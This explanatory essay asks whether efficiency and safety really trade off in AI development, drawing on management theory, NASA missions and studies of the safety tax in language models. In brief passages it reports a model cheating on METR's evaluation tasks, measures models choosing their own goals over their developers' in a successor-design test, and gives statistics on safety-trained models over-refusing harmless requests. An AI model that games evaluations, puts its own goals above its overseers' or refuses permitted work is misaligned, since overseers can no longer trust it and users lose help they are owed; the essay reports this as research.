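# Efficiency and Safety in AI Development: Is the Trade-off Real, and Can It Be Dissolved?

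## What is given up for what when efficiency is set against safety?

AI developers and regulators often describe efficiency and safety as being in conflict. Efficiency means getting more result for the same time, money or computing power, while safety means reducing the chance or size of serious harm from building or using a system. A company that tests a new model for an extra month releases it a month later, and a chatbot that declines to discuss dangerous chemicals will also turn away some chemistry students. People disagree about whether losses like these are unavoidable. The question matters most for frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable AI models.

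### Which efficiency, and which safety?

"Efficiency" can mean the speed of development (the calendar time from starting work on a model to releasing it), the money, staff and computing power used, or the usefulness of the finished product to its users. One decision can affect these differently. Hiring more testers brings the release forward but increases spending. A filter that blocks suspicious requests barely changes the release date but makes the product less useful to anyone it blocks by mistake.

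What safety means depends on the harm to be prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, and divides malfunctions into unreliability and loss of control. This gives three kinds of safety. Safety against accidents covers unintended failures, such as fabricated facts, flawed code or bad medical advice. Safety against misuse covers people using a system for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Safety against loss of human control covers systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet pose this last risk, though the relevant abilities were improving.

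Three kinds of efficiency and three of safety make nine possible conflicts, and a finding about one pair is not evidence about the others. For example, training an AI coding agent to make fewer mistakes makes it both more useful and safer against accidents, so that pair does not conflict. But an agent that writes working code can also help write malware, so usefulness can conflict with safety against misuse. Neither fact shows how many months of research it would take to be confident that the agent will stay under human control.

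Some conflicts are between different safety aims rather than between safety and efficiency. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reviews earlier work on these conflicts, including West and Aydin's "alignment paradox", in which the methods that train a language model to behave well also give attackers something to exploit. A developer who complains about a safety measure's drawbacks may therefore mean that it weakened some other kind of safety.

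### The trade-off curve

For a given pair, such as speed of development and safety against accidents, let S(e) be the most safety obtainable at efficiency e with the methods and resources at hand. The graph of S(e) is the trade-off curve, and it slopes down wherever extra efficiency requires giving up safety. A developer whose safety equals S(e) is on the curve and can gain speed only by accepting less safety. If its safety falls short of S(e), usually because of some kind of waste, it is inside the curve and could improve speed or safety without reducing the other. New methods or extra resources shift the curve outward.

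Management theory used this curve long before anyone applied it to AI. Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy?*, called it the "productivity frontier", meaning the most value a firm can deliver for a given cost if it follows best practice throughout. In the 1980s, many manufacturers assumed that fewer defects meant higher costs. Japanese firms then offered both lower cost and better quality, and Western firms that copied their methods improved on both counts. Porter attributed the illusory trade-off to wasted effort, poor control and weak coordination.

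Porter wrote that the trade-off is "very real indeed" at the frontier, where a company has already caught up with best practice. Honda had done so by 1995, and the only way it could find to make the American Civic cheaper was to cut features, so it replaced the rear disc brakes with drum brakes.

AI researchers draw a similar curve between capability and alignment, meaning how closely a system keeps to its intended goals. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, puts a number on the exchange:

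$$CAR_c = \frac{Q_c - Q_0}{GDI_c}$$

Here Q₀ is the quality of the system's work at the start, Q_c is its quality after c cycles, and GDI_c is the total loss of alignment by then. A high ratio means a large gain in capability for each unit of alignment lost, but it is only an average. A project with a poor ratio may be on the curve, at a stretch where more capability requires a large loss of alignment, or inside it because of a clumsy method. The ratio alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

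Nobody knows the exact shape of the trade-off curve between efficiency and safety for frontier AI, so it is hard to promise a given level of both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. One kind of policy caps the risk and accepts whatever delay that requires. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly limit on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent. The other kind caps the delay and lets the risk vary. Whether a lab can stay within both limits depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which is uncertain in advance. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the model's full-speed benchmark and 8 percent under one of the alternatives, but both figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

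### Dissolving a trade-off: an invented example

Dissolving a trade-off means removing the need to choose. The three ways to do this are ending waste, finding a better method, and relaxing a binding constraint, which is a limit that forces the choice, such as time, staff, knowledge or a rival's pace. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A developer has just trained a model with 100 serious faults. One team of evaluators needs 20 days to run the full set of tests, which catches 90 of the faults. The developer wants to release sooner.

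| Option | Days from end of training to release | Faults caught, of 100 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests, one team | 20 | 90 | Starting point |
| Half the tests | 10 | 75 | Moving along the curve |
| Four days of tests done before training ends | 16 | 90 | Ending waste |
| A better test | 12 | 95 | Shifting the curve |
| Twice the evaluators | 10 | 90 | Relaxing a constraint |

Halving the tests raises the number of faults that reach users from 10 to 25 out of 100, although the drop in faults caught, from 90 to 75, looks mild.

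Starting early uses only time the team had spent idle while training finished, but it depends on the unfinished model resembling the finished one in whatever the early tests measure. A better test improves both figures at once, but somebody has to invent it, and managers can't schedule when that will happen.

Doubling the number of evaluators works because staff was the binding constraint, so more computers would not have helped. But the developer has to pay the extra evaluators, which turns part of the conflict between speed and safety into one between cost and safety. The expense will hardly matter to a rich company but might matter to a small one.

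Some of the conflict remains even after all of this. Suppose one of the tests is to watch the finished model in trial use for five days. The trial needs almost no staff and can run alongside the other tests, so two teams still finish everything in ten days, and four teams in five. Eight teams would finish their own work in two and a half days and then wait for the trial to end. The trial can't begin until training is over, so a developer who insists on releasing on day three has to drop it, which is a real trade-off between efficiency and safety.

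The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Outside evaluators have often had less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the disclosed figures from public documents, using an AI model for much of the search. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Many developers disclose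 no duration, so the list cannot give an industry average.

A reported case also shows movement along the curve, from thorough testing toward speed. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which cites the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later o3. "Days" may understate the time, since miclchen's list has METR working on o3 and a sister model for two to three weeks. People involved described the testing as less thorough. If better tools had made up for the lost months, the testing should have stayed as thorough as before.

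More time does not always make a safety evaluation more reliable. METR (2026) had access to the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when evaluating it, but the model cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. The evaluation was limited by its method, so extra weeks with the same tests would probably have helped little.

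The invented developer also knows its catch rate, which real developers do not. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. A developer can therefore move a long way down the curve without noticing. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

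### Three positions

Bengio and colleagues present the trade-off as real, but in measured terms. Companies "may face" a choice between releasing faster and investing in reducing risk, because a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious one, a mechanism examined in research on races between developers. Many of the harms are also externalities, meaning they fall on people other than the decision-makers, so firms have less reason to pay to prevent them.

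*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues that faster development leaves less time, at each level of capability, for research that would let developers handle more capable systems safely. It borrows a simple model from Carlsmith with two moving levels: the "safety range", the highest capability a developer can handle safely, and the "capability frontier", the highest it has reached. While the safety range is ahead, development is safe at any speed. Once the frontier catches up, only restraint keeps development safe. Some people in the industry share the worry about speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

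**The trade-off hides other problems.** In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", the article's term for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. An essay in Lawfare similarly objects that talk of a race turns every policy choice into a zero-sum contest of speed.

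If they are right, the wrong thing gets the blame and the actual obstacle remains. Abiri's main example comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than to its digital regulation. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules impose real burdens, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year. This evidence concerns whole economies, so it has little bearing on whether a developer should test a model for ten days or twenty.

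Safe Superintelligence has staked its existence on the view that people can dissolve the trade-off. It says it will solve safety and capabilities "in tandem" through technical breakthroughs, and that its business model insulates it from short-term commercial pressure. In the terms used above, it hopes to shift the curve and relax a constraint. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and might be close to showing its first product, so outsiders had no product to judge it by at that point.

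Others argue for rules and public investment. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch proposes procedural safeguards based on existing law and calls them "low-cost", which implies that they still cost something. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that safety spending helps emerging economies to innovate.

Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on a reference website, suggests that technical work does not have to eliminate the efficiency gap between safe AI systems and the best unsafe ones, a version of what researchers call the safety tax. It only has to make the gap small enough for laws and norms to cover the rest. The essay's guess is that society can probably manage a gap of 10 percent through informal cooperation among researchers and some regulation. A tenfold gap would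 be much harder to manage, because money invested in unsafe systems would compound faster. On the essay's rough figures, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the owners' share of influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, and preventing that would require very tight controls.

The three positions predict different things. If the conflict is a cover for waste or a bad incentive, removing the waste or incentive should improve both speed and safety without a new method or added resources. If people can dissolve the conflict, a better method or more staff should improve both. If it is real, every attempt to improve both should make one of them worse. Each prediction applies to one pair at a time, so all three could hold for different pairs at the same company.

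## Must every organisation give up some care to work faster?

Two theories of work that predate the debate about AI give nearly opposite answers. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, holds that nobody can maximise speed and care at the same time. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to management theory, taught that a conflict between two sensible aims usually rests on a false assumption, which someone can find and remove. Hollnagel wrote about preventing accidents, whereas Goldratt wrote mostly about factories and profit, so applying Goldratt's method to safety stretches it beyond its original use.

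### Shortcuts that usually work

Hollnagel set out the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off principle in a 2009 book. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides on air traffic management, divides the resources for any activity into what people spend preparing it and what they spend doing it. If T is the time available, p the time spent preparing and d the time spent doing, then

$$p + d \le T$$

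Once people are using all of T, an extra hour of checking takes an hour away from the work. They may do the wrong thing if they prepare too little, or act too late if they prepare too much. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of the book, quotes the example of a radar operator who must decide whether an approaching object is friend or foe, when either a wrong answer or waiting to be sure could be fatal. According to Hollnagel, people pressed for output cut thoroughness until they meet their output goals, and people pressed for safety slow down until they meet their safety goals.

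Saving time is often sensible because people rarely know exactly how long a job will take or when something will interrupt it. In a passage the blogger mamund (2014) copied from the book, Hollnagel points out that finishing early leaves a reserve for surprises and some time to think about doing the job better. The slides give an example from Frankfurt airport, where controllers save about 1.7 seconds by shortening a standard radio message. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, and more than 50 aircraft can arrive in a busy hour, so saving even one second per transmission frees about 11 minutes of radio time in that hour.

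The same kind of shortcut can end badly. Hollnagel retells a case from a 1931 safety textbook in which a saw operator lost a thumb after pushing a board past the blade by hand instead of with the push stick. The operator had done this more than 1,500 times over three months without injury. In Hollnagel's view, success and failure both come from these everyday adjustments, so a manager who bans them will also lose the work they make possible. Workers sometimes use this deliberately in a "work-to-rule", a mild form of strike in which they slow the organisation by following every procedure to the letter.

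However, the principle is about thoroughness, which is not the same as safety. The sum above shows that time spent checking is not available for other work, but not that every hour of checking prevents accidents, and Hollnagel doesn't claim that it does. In another passage on mamund's blog, he writes that making everyone thorough would devastate productivity "without necessarily improving safety". He suggests insisting on thoroughness where one part of a system hands over to another and a mistake would matter most. An organisation that moved its checks to those points could become safer without spending more time checking.

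### Drift towards the boundary

Hollnagel's principle describes single choices, while *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes what happens when many people make such choices for years. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

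People inside this space keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push to lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures steadily move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. For example, a crew skips a step and nothing goes wrong, so the shorter routine becomes normal and the next variation starts from there.

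Backup systems can hide this movement. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. All three fail together once in a million emergencies. If the staff let one safeguard decay until it is useless, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Yet a plant with one emergency a month would still go more than 800 years, on average, between accidents, so nobody working there would learn from experience that the risk had risen.

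Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrügge in 1987. A shipyard had installed extra equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the operator carried too many passengers. Managers also put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure. These people worked in separate departments and companies, each trying to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen read the court reports on the Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters the same way.

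These cases are all disasters, which weakens them as evidence for a general law. An investigator who works backwards from a disaster will find cost pressure in almost any company. A fair test would also include companies that faced the same pressure and kept their safety margins. Rasmussen mentions field studies of American aircraft carriers, whose crews stayed highly reliable through constant learning and overlapping duties. But the carriers are a poor comparison for a ferry company, because a navy doesn't compete for customers.

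Rasmussen considered three remedies. An organisation can widen the margin between normal work and the boundary, but people tend to respond by taking more risks (risk compensation), as studies of drivers with anti-lock brakes had found. Safety campaigns can counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while they continue. Rasmussen had the most hope for making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. He expected this to improve effectiveness as well as safety, because people who know where the danger starts don't need excessive margins.

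In that case, the main limit is how well the organisation knows the conditions for safe operation. Engineers can often calculate these in advance for a chemical or nuclear plant, but Rasmussen considered doing so for less structured kinds of work an open research problem. He also warned that designers can't rely on past accidents to guide them when a single accident would be unacceptable.

### Goldratt's evaporating cloud

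Goldratt's method starts with a diagram. In his 1990 book, as reproduced by Web del Sol, an objective A has two requirements, B and C. B depends on doing D, and C depends on doing the opposite of D. In a scarcity version, B needs some amount of D, C needs a further amount, and there isn't enough for both. If D is time, this version describes Hollnagel's problem.

Goldratt's next step was to write down the assumption behind each link and look for a false one. Finding one removes the conflict without a compromise, hence the name "evaporating cloud". In his study guide to the book, the accounting professor Martin explains Goldratt's example of batch sizes in a factory. Large batches save on setting up the machines, while small ones save on storage. Textbooks taught managers to find the cheapest compromise, assuming that the cost of each setup was fixed. Just-in-time manufacturers then showed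 that they could cut that cost drastically.

The standard formula for batch size shows how far this dissolves the conflict. Let s be the cost of one setup, N the number of items needed each year and h the yearly cost of storing one item. The cheapest batch size Q and the resulting yearly cost K of setups and storage are

$$Q = \sqrt{\frac{2sN}{h}}, \qquad K = \sqrt{2sNh}$$

Cutting the setup cost by 99 percent reduces both the best batch size and the yearly cost to a tenth of what they were. The conflict is much smaller, but as long as setups cost anything, there is still a best compromise to calculate.

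The diagram also fits an AI developer who has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it longer. Here efficiency means speed of development, and safety means protection against misuse, such as using the model for cyberattacks. The shared goal is a business that provides useful models without helping criminals. To reach it, the developer needs to win customers, which calls for releasing now, and to find dangerous abilities before criminals do, which calls for testing longer.

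| Link | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and winning customers | The business needs income from this release soon | Savings or existing products can cover its costs |
| Goal and finding dangers | An undiscovered ability could do serious harm | The model adds nothing to what criminals can already get |
| Winning customers and releasing now | Customers will not wait | Rivals delay too, or customers commit in advance |
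| Finding dangers and testing longer | Only more days will reveal the dangers | More staff or better tests find them in the same time |
| Releasing now and testing longer | Everyone gets the model at once | Vetted customers get it first, while testing continues |

A developer can avoid the trade-off if any one of these assumptions is false, but some ways of avoiding it have drawbacks. Releasing a model to vetted customers first, for example, delays income from everyone else. It also isn't possible for a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

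A hurried developer will also be tempted to declare an assumption false without checking. Hollnagel's list of everyday shortcuts includes "Normally OK, no need to check", and a developer could easily use it to dismiss the assumption that an undiscovered ability could do serious harm. The method's safety therefore depends on how strong the evidence against the assumption is. *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)*, a practitioner's website, treats as central the idea that there are "no conflicts in nature", only erroneous assumptions, which is a broader claim than the batch-size example supports.

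### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In the 1990s, NASA made an expensive attempt to work faster without giving up care. In May 1992 its new administrator, Daniel Goldin, asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" Goldin wanted to save money and development time. The spacecraft carried no people, and NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) interpreted "safety" in that speech as mission success.

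Drawing on a history by Howard McCurdy, Ward (2010) reports in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* that nine of the first ten missions succeeded. Mars Pathfinder, which landed a rover in 1997, cost a fifteenth as much as the Viking mission to Mars two decades earlier. A probe to the asteroid Eros launched 27 months after NASA funded it and cost $122 million instead of the estimated $200 million. It also landed on the asteroid, although it wasn't designed to.

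Then four of five missions failed in 1999. In all, six of the 16 missions failed, a success rate of 63 percent. The failure rate depends on which missions are counted. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reported Goldin's figure for the whole agency, which was 146 payloads launched in eight years with ten failed missions. The assessment team looked at six Mars and deep-space missions and found three failures. Two of the three, Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 probes, had travelled together.

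Mars Polar Lander and Mars Climate Orbiter were the two best-known losses of 1999. The orbiter flew into the Martian atmosphere because Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, had supplied navigation data in English instead of metric units. The assessment team regarded such errors as inevitable in complex projects and asked why nobody had caught this one. It found that engineers had not tested the software adequately and that the navigators lacked training. The navigators had also seen anomalies during the flight but had not investigated them enough to find the cause.

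The inquiries blamed slightly different things. According to Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000), the board that investigated the orbiter compared eight failure investigations and found that inadequate reviews, poor risk management, too little testing and poor communication kept recurring. It concluded that some projects had emphasised cutting cost and schedule too much. The assessment team thought the approach was sound if "properly applied", but could find no official definition of it, and project managers had each worked out their own version. Goldin admitted to a Senate panel that he had "pushed too hard" and stretched the system too thin.

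Spaceflight Now reported that a later NASA review found the approach had encouraged people to take risks "with insufficient guidance as to the boundaries". This is close to Rasmussen's diagnosis. Managers had strong incentives to save time and money, but could not clearly see at what point doing so became dangerous.

Ward, a US Air Force officer who admires the programme, prefers to count successes per dollar. All 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single traditional mission to Saturn, and ten of them succeeded. That measure is reasonable for unmanned probes, where the agency that takes the risk also bears most of the loss, but bad where failures kill people or harm outsiders. Ward concedes that thousands of failures would be far less attractive with astronauts on board.

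Ward also argues that a flawed method would have produced failures spread evenly over the years. Instead they clustered late, which is hard to attribute to luck. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 16 missions, the chance of at most one in the first ten would have been under 1 percent, though this somewhat overstates the case because Ward chose where to divide the list after seeing the results. But Rasmussen's model predicts this pattern, with early successes followed by further cuts until the margin is gone. Ward's own list of possible explanations includes NASA having "pushed the envelope too far".

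The successful missions had also given up some capability. McCurdy concluded that engineers could cut cost and time without losing much reliability if they accepted "modest reductions in spacecraft capability". Projects ran into trouble when managers cut budgets and schedules faster than they simplified the spacecraft. The manager of the asteroid probe turned down many good ideas and later said that adopting even half of them would have prevented the spacecraft from being built. So NASA did improve on its old combination of cost, speed and reliability, partly by building less capable spacecraft.

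### Do the theories contradict each other?

Hollnagel's and Goldratt's arguments mostly apply to different stretches of time. Hollnagel's limit holds at a given moment, with the staff, tools and hours that people have. Goldratt's assumptions can change over months or years, as setup costs did, and each change moves the trade-off curve outward. Hollnagel allows for this in a set of slides, which state, "Efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present." Building a better test takes people away from other work, so an organisation always rushing to meet the next deadline may never build one.

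Rasmussen adds a reason to doubt that the gains will last. The hypothetical developer's new test was both faster and more thorough than the old one. Under pressure, managers could keep trimming it until it caught only as many faults as the old test had. The developer would still work faster than with the old test, but all of the benefit would have gone to speed.

Researchers disagree about whether any conflict between speed and care remains once every false assumption is corrected. Evidence could help settle this, but some of the theories are harder to test than others. No observation could refute Hollnagel's point that an hour used for one task can't be used for another. His claim about shortcuts is easier to test. It would be wrong if the shortcuts found before accidents were rare on ordinary days, but investigators seldom study ordinary days. It would count against Rasmussen's theory if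 companies had kept their safety margins through decades of cost pressure without any special effort to do so.

The strong version of Goldratt's view is the hardest to test, because its supporters can answer every failed search by telling people to keep looking. A fairer test would set a deadline and list the assumptions in advance. Deep Space 1, one of NASA's successful missions, would have passed. Its managers ran into serious problems, found that the launch date was flexible, and took several extra months while dropping some of the requirements. A mission to Mars is much harder to delay by a few months, because Earth and Mars line up for a launch only about every 26 months.

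## What does safety cost a language model, and can the cost be removed?

Researchers can measure a trade-off more cleanly in a language model than in a factory or a space programme, because they can give safety training to one copy of a model, leave another copy as it was, and put both through the same tests. If the safety-trained copy is worse at mathematics or costs more to run, the difference is the safety tax, also called the alignment tax.

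Most safety training comes late in a model's development. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then uses example requests with good responses to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that such responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour responses with high scores. A model uses the same weights to solve an equation and to refuse to help build a weapon, so a change that improves one ability can weaken the other.

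*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. The concern then was that safety training might weaken language models. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported the same problem in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

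### Training on unfamiliar text

Xie and colleagues measured how much training against misuse reduced the usefulness of s1.1-7B, a research model with 7 billion weights. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and responded safely to 38.3 percent of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, a dataset by Huang and colleagues in which the same short piece of reasoning precedes each refusal. The average share of harmful requests it answered safely rose to 99.5 percent, but its average accuracy on the four tests fell to 18.5 percent. On a set of 500 advanced mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent.

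Their explanation starts from what fine-tuning does. With N examples, it minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_\theta(r_i, a_i \mid x_i)$$

where x is a request, r the example reasoning, a the example answer, and f the probability that a model with weights θ would write that reasoning and answer. If the model would hardly ever write such a text, the probability is low and the loss is high, so training has to change the model's habits a good deal. Developers often take their examples from a stronger model or from human writers. Xie and colleagues suspected that this unfamiliar writing, and not the lesson about safety, did most of the damage.

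To test the idea, they gave the model each example's reasoning with the instruction "Express this reasoning in your own words", and had it rephrase the answers similarly. They kept the original text whenever a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) or commented on the task instead of doing it. Then they trained the model as before. They tried this on three datasets, with the following results in percent.

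| Training text | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points of accuracy the model had lost. Rewriting STAR-1, whose examples reason at more length about a written policy, recovered only 3.4 of 17.1. With each of the three rewritten datasets, the model was still 9 to 16 points below its original accuracy, so unfamiliar writing cannot fully explain the loss.

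The small drop in safety with DirectRefusal, from 99.5 to 96.3 percent, also looks larger as a count of failures. On one test of 250 requests, many worded to get round a model's safeguards, the model trained on the original text gave 3 unsafe responses and the model trained on the rewritten text gave 22. Rewriting clearly moved the trade-off curve outward, but it also made the model somewhat less safe. The same happened with a larger model of 32 billion weights. Ordinary training cut its accuracy from 68.4 to 47.0 percent, and rewriting brought it back up to 60.1, while safety fell from 97.0 to 93.9.

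Xie and colleagues also found that the model lost more accuracy when its writing changed more. They trained copies of the model on 100, 300 and 600 of the original examples. With more examples, the copies' solutions to mathematics problems became less like the untrained model's, and accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. When they kept the number at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, the solutions became more like the untrained model's again by most of their measures, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent.

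This second experiment is the better evidence because it changed the wording but kept the lesson about safety the same. But both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4 percent in one and 29.0 percent in the other, so results may vary a lot between runs. Rewriting may also have made the examples longer or more varied, which could explain part of the recovery.

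The scoring method is another reason for caution. It limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens, so a model that reasons at length could run out of room on a problem it could solve. On one broad test of knowledge, the reasoning model scored 28.7 percent before safety training, half the score of an ordinary model of the same size. The cap may partly explain that low score, and some of the measured loss in accuracy from safety training could then reflect a change in how long the model reasons rather than in what it can work out.

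One variant of the experiment showed no tax. Xie and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing all of the model's existing ones. After training on rewritten text, the model reached 59.2 percent accuracy and 98.7 percent safety, both higher than before training. Strangely, training the same way on the original text left each of the three scores in the safety average unchanged to the decimal place, as if the training had had no effect. The result is promising, but somebody should repeat it before a developer relies on it.

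### A tax paid in refusals

A model that refused everything would get full marks for safety on these tests. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal separately, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. In Xie and colleagues' study, the model refused none of the harmless requests in one such test before safety training, and about half of them after training on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 examples.

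Training on R1-ACT did much less damage, and the model still answered 81.2 percent of the harmless requests. R1-ACT includes examples of harmless requests, which teach the model to reason that nothing is wrong and then answer. When Xie and colleagues used only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, the share of harmless requests answered fell to 43.8 percent. Ten examples were enough to raise average safety from 38.3 percent to between 88 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset. A model can apparently learn to refuse with very little training, but it needs much more varied training to learn which requests it should answer.

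This matters for a more ambitious attempt to remove the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, on models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion weights. They use reinforcement learning and train on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, let g_s be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and g_r the change that would most improve reasoning. If these two changes pull partly in opposite directions, their inner product is negative, and a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the part of g_s that opposes g_r:

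$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

When there is no conflict, the minimum is zero and g_s does not change. The guarantee strictly holds only for very small steps. Real training uses larger steps, for which Sun and colleagues can only put an upper limit on the damage.

On average, the models kept their abilities. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 64.8 percent on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, down from 65.5, while its safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. A model twice that size gained half a point of ability. But the 7-billion-weight model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on one of the programming tests. The 671-billion-weight model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, lost 1.3 points on a broad test of knowledge.

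But the safer models refused far more harmless requests. Training raised the 7-billion-weight model's refusal rate for harmless requests in three over-refusal tests from 4.67 percent to 47.67 percent. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.33 percent, but lowered safety by about three points. The main results on reasoning appear to come from the version without the extra training, because the safety scores match exactly. So that version kept its skill at mathematics, but refused almost half of the harmless requests in these tests. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the tests consist of requests that look suspicious. Most rival methods did worse than Sun and colleagues' method. The exception refused only 2 percent of harmless requests, but responded safely to only 59 percent of harmful ones.

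Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while models were still learning from documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and made about 1 percent of the training text synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. Here, safety meant protection against loss of control. One test question asked a model to design its successor and offered a choice between the developers' goals and the model's own.

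The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The benefit persisted after ordinary safety training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, models with the extra documents made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for models without them.

The models' average score on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, which Tice and colleagues call minimal. The average started at only 49 percent, so the models lost up to a twelfth of their score. On a test of elementary science, accuracy fell from 85 to 74 percent when the documents were present throughout training, but only to 83 percent when the researchers added them near the end. Each model took about 20,000 hours to train on Nvidia H100 processors, so the researchers trained each version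 only once and could not tell how much of the loss was due to chance. Their models were also too weak for realistic tests of loss of control, in which a model would have to carry out a long task instead of choosing between two described actions.

### Screening conversations cheaply

These experiments all used research models and mostly measured damage to the models' abilities. A company with millions of users must also consider the computing power that safeguards use every day to check conversations. Anthropic has published figures for this for Claude, its deployed model.

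*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests a safeguard built from classifiers, which are separate AI models that estimate whether a conversation is harmful. One classifier checks users' requests and another checks the model's responses, to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the guarded system refused more than 95 percent of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

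A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a cheaper system. They began by making the safeguard dearer. A new classifier read each response together with the request that had prompted it, which made harmful exchanges easier to recognise but cost about 50 percent more than the 2025 design. To bring the cost down, they put a cheap screen in front of it, so that the expensive classifier only had to read the exchanges that the screen flagged. If the screen costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive classifier costs c₂, and the screen passes on a fraction p of the traffic, the average cost is

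$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

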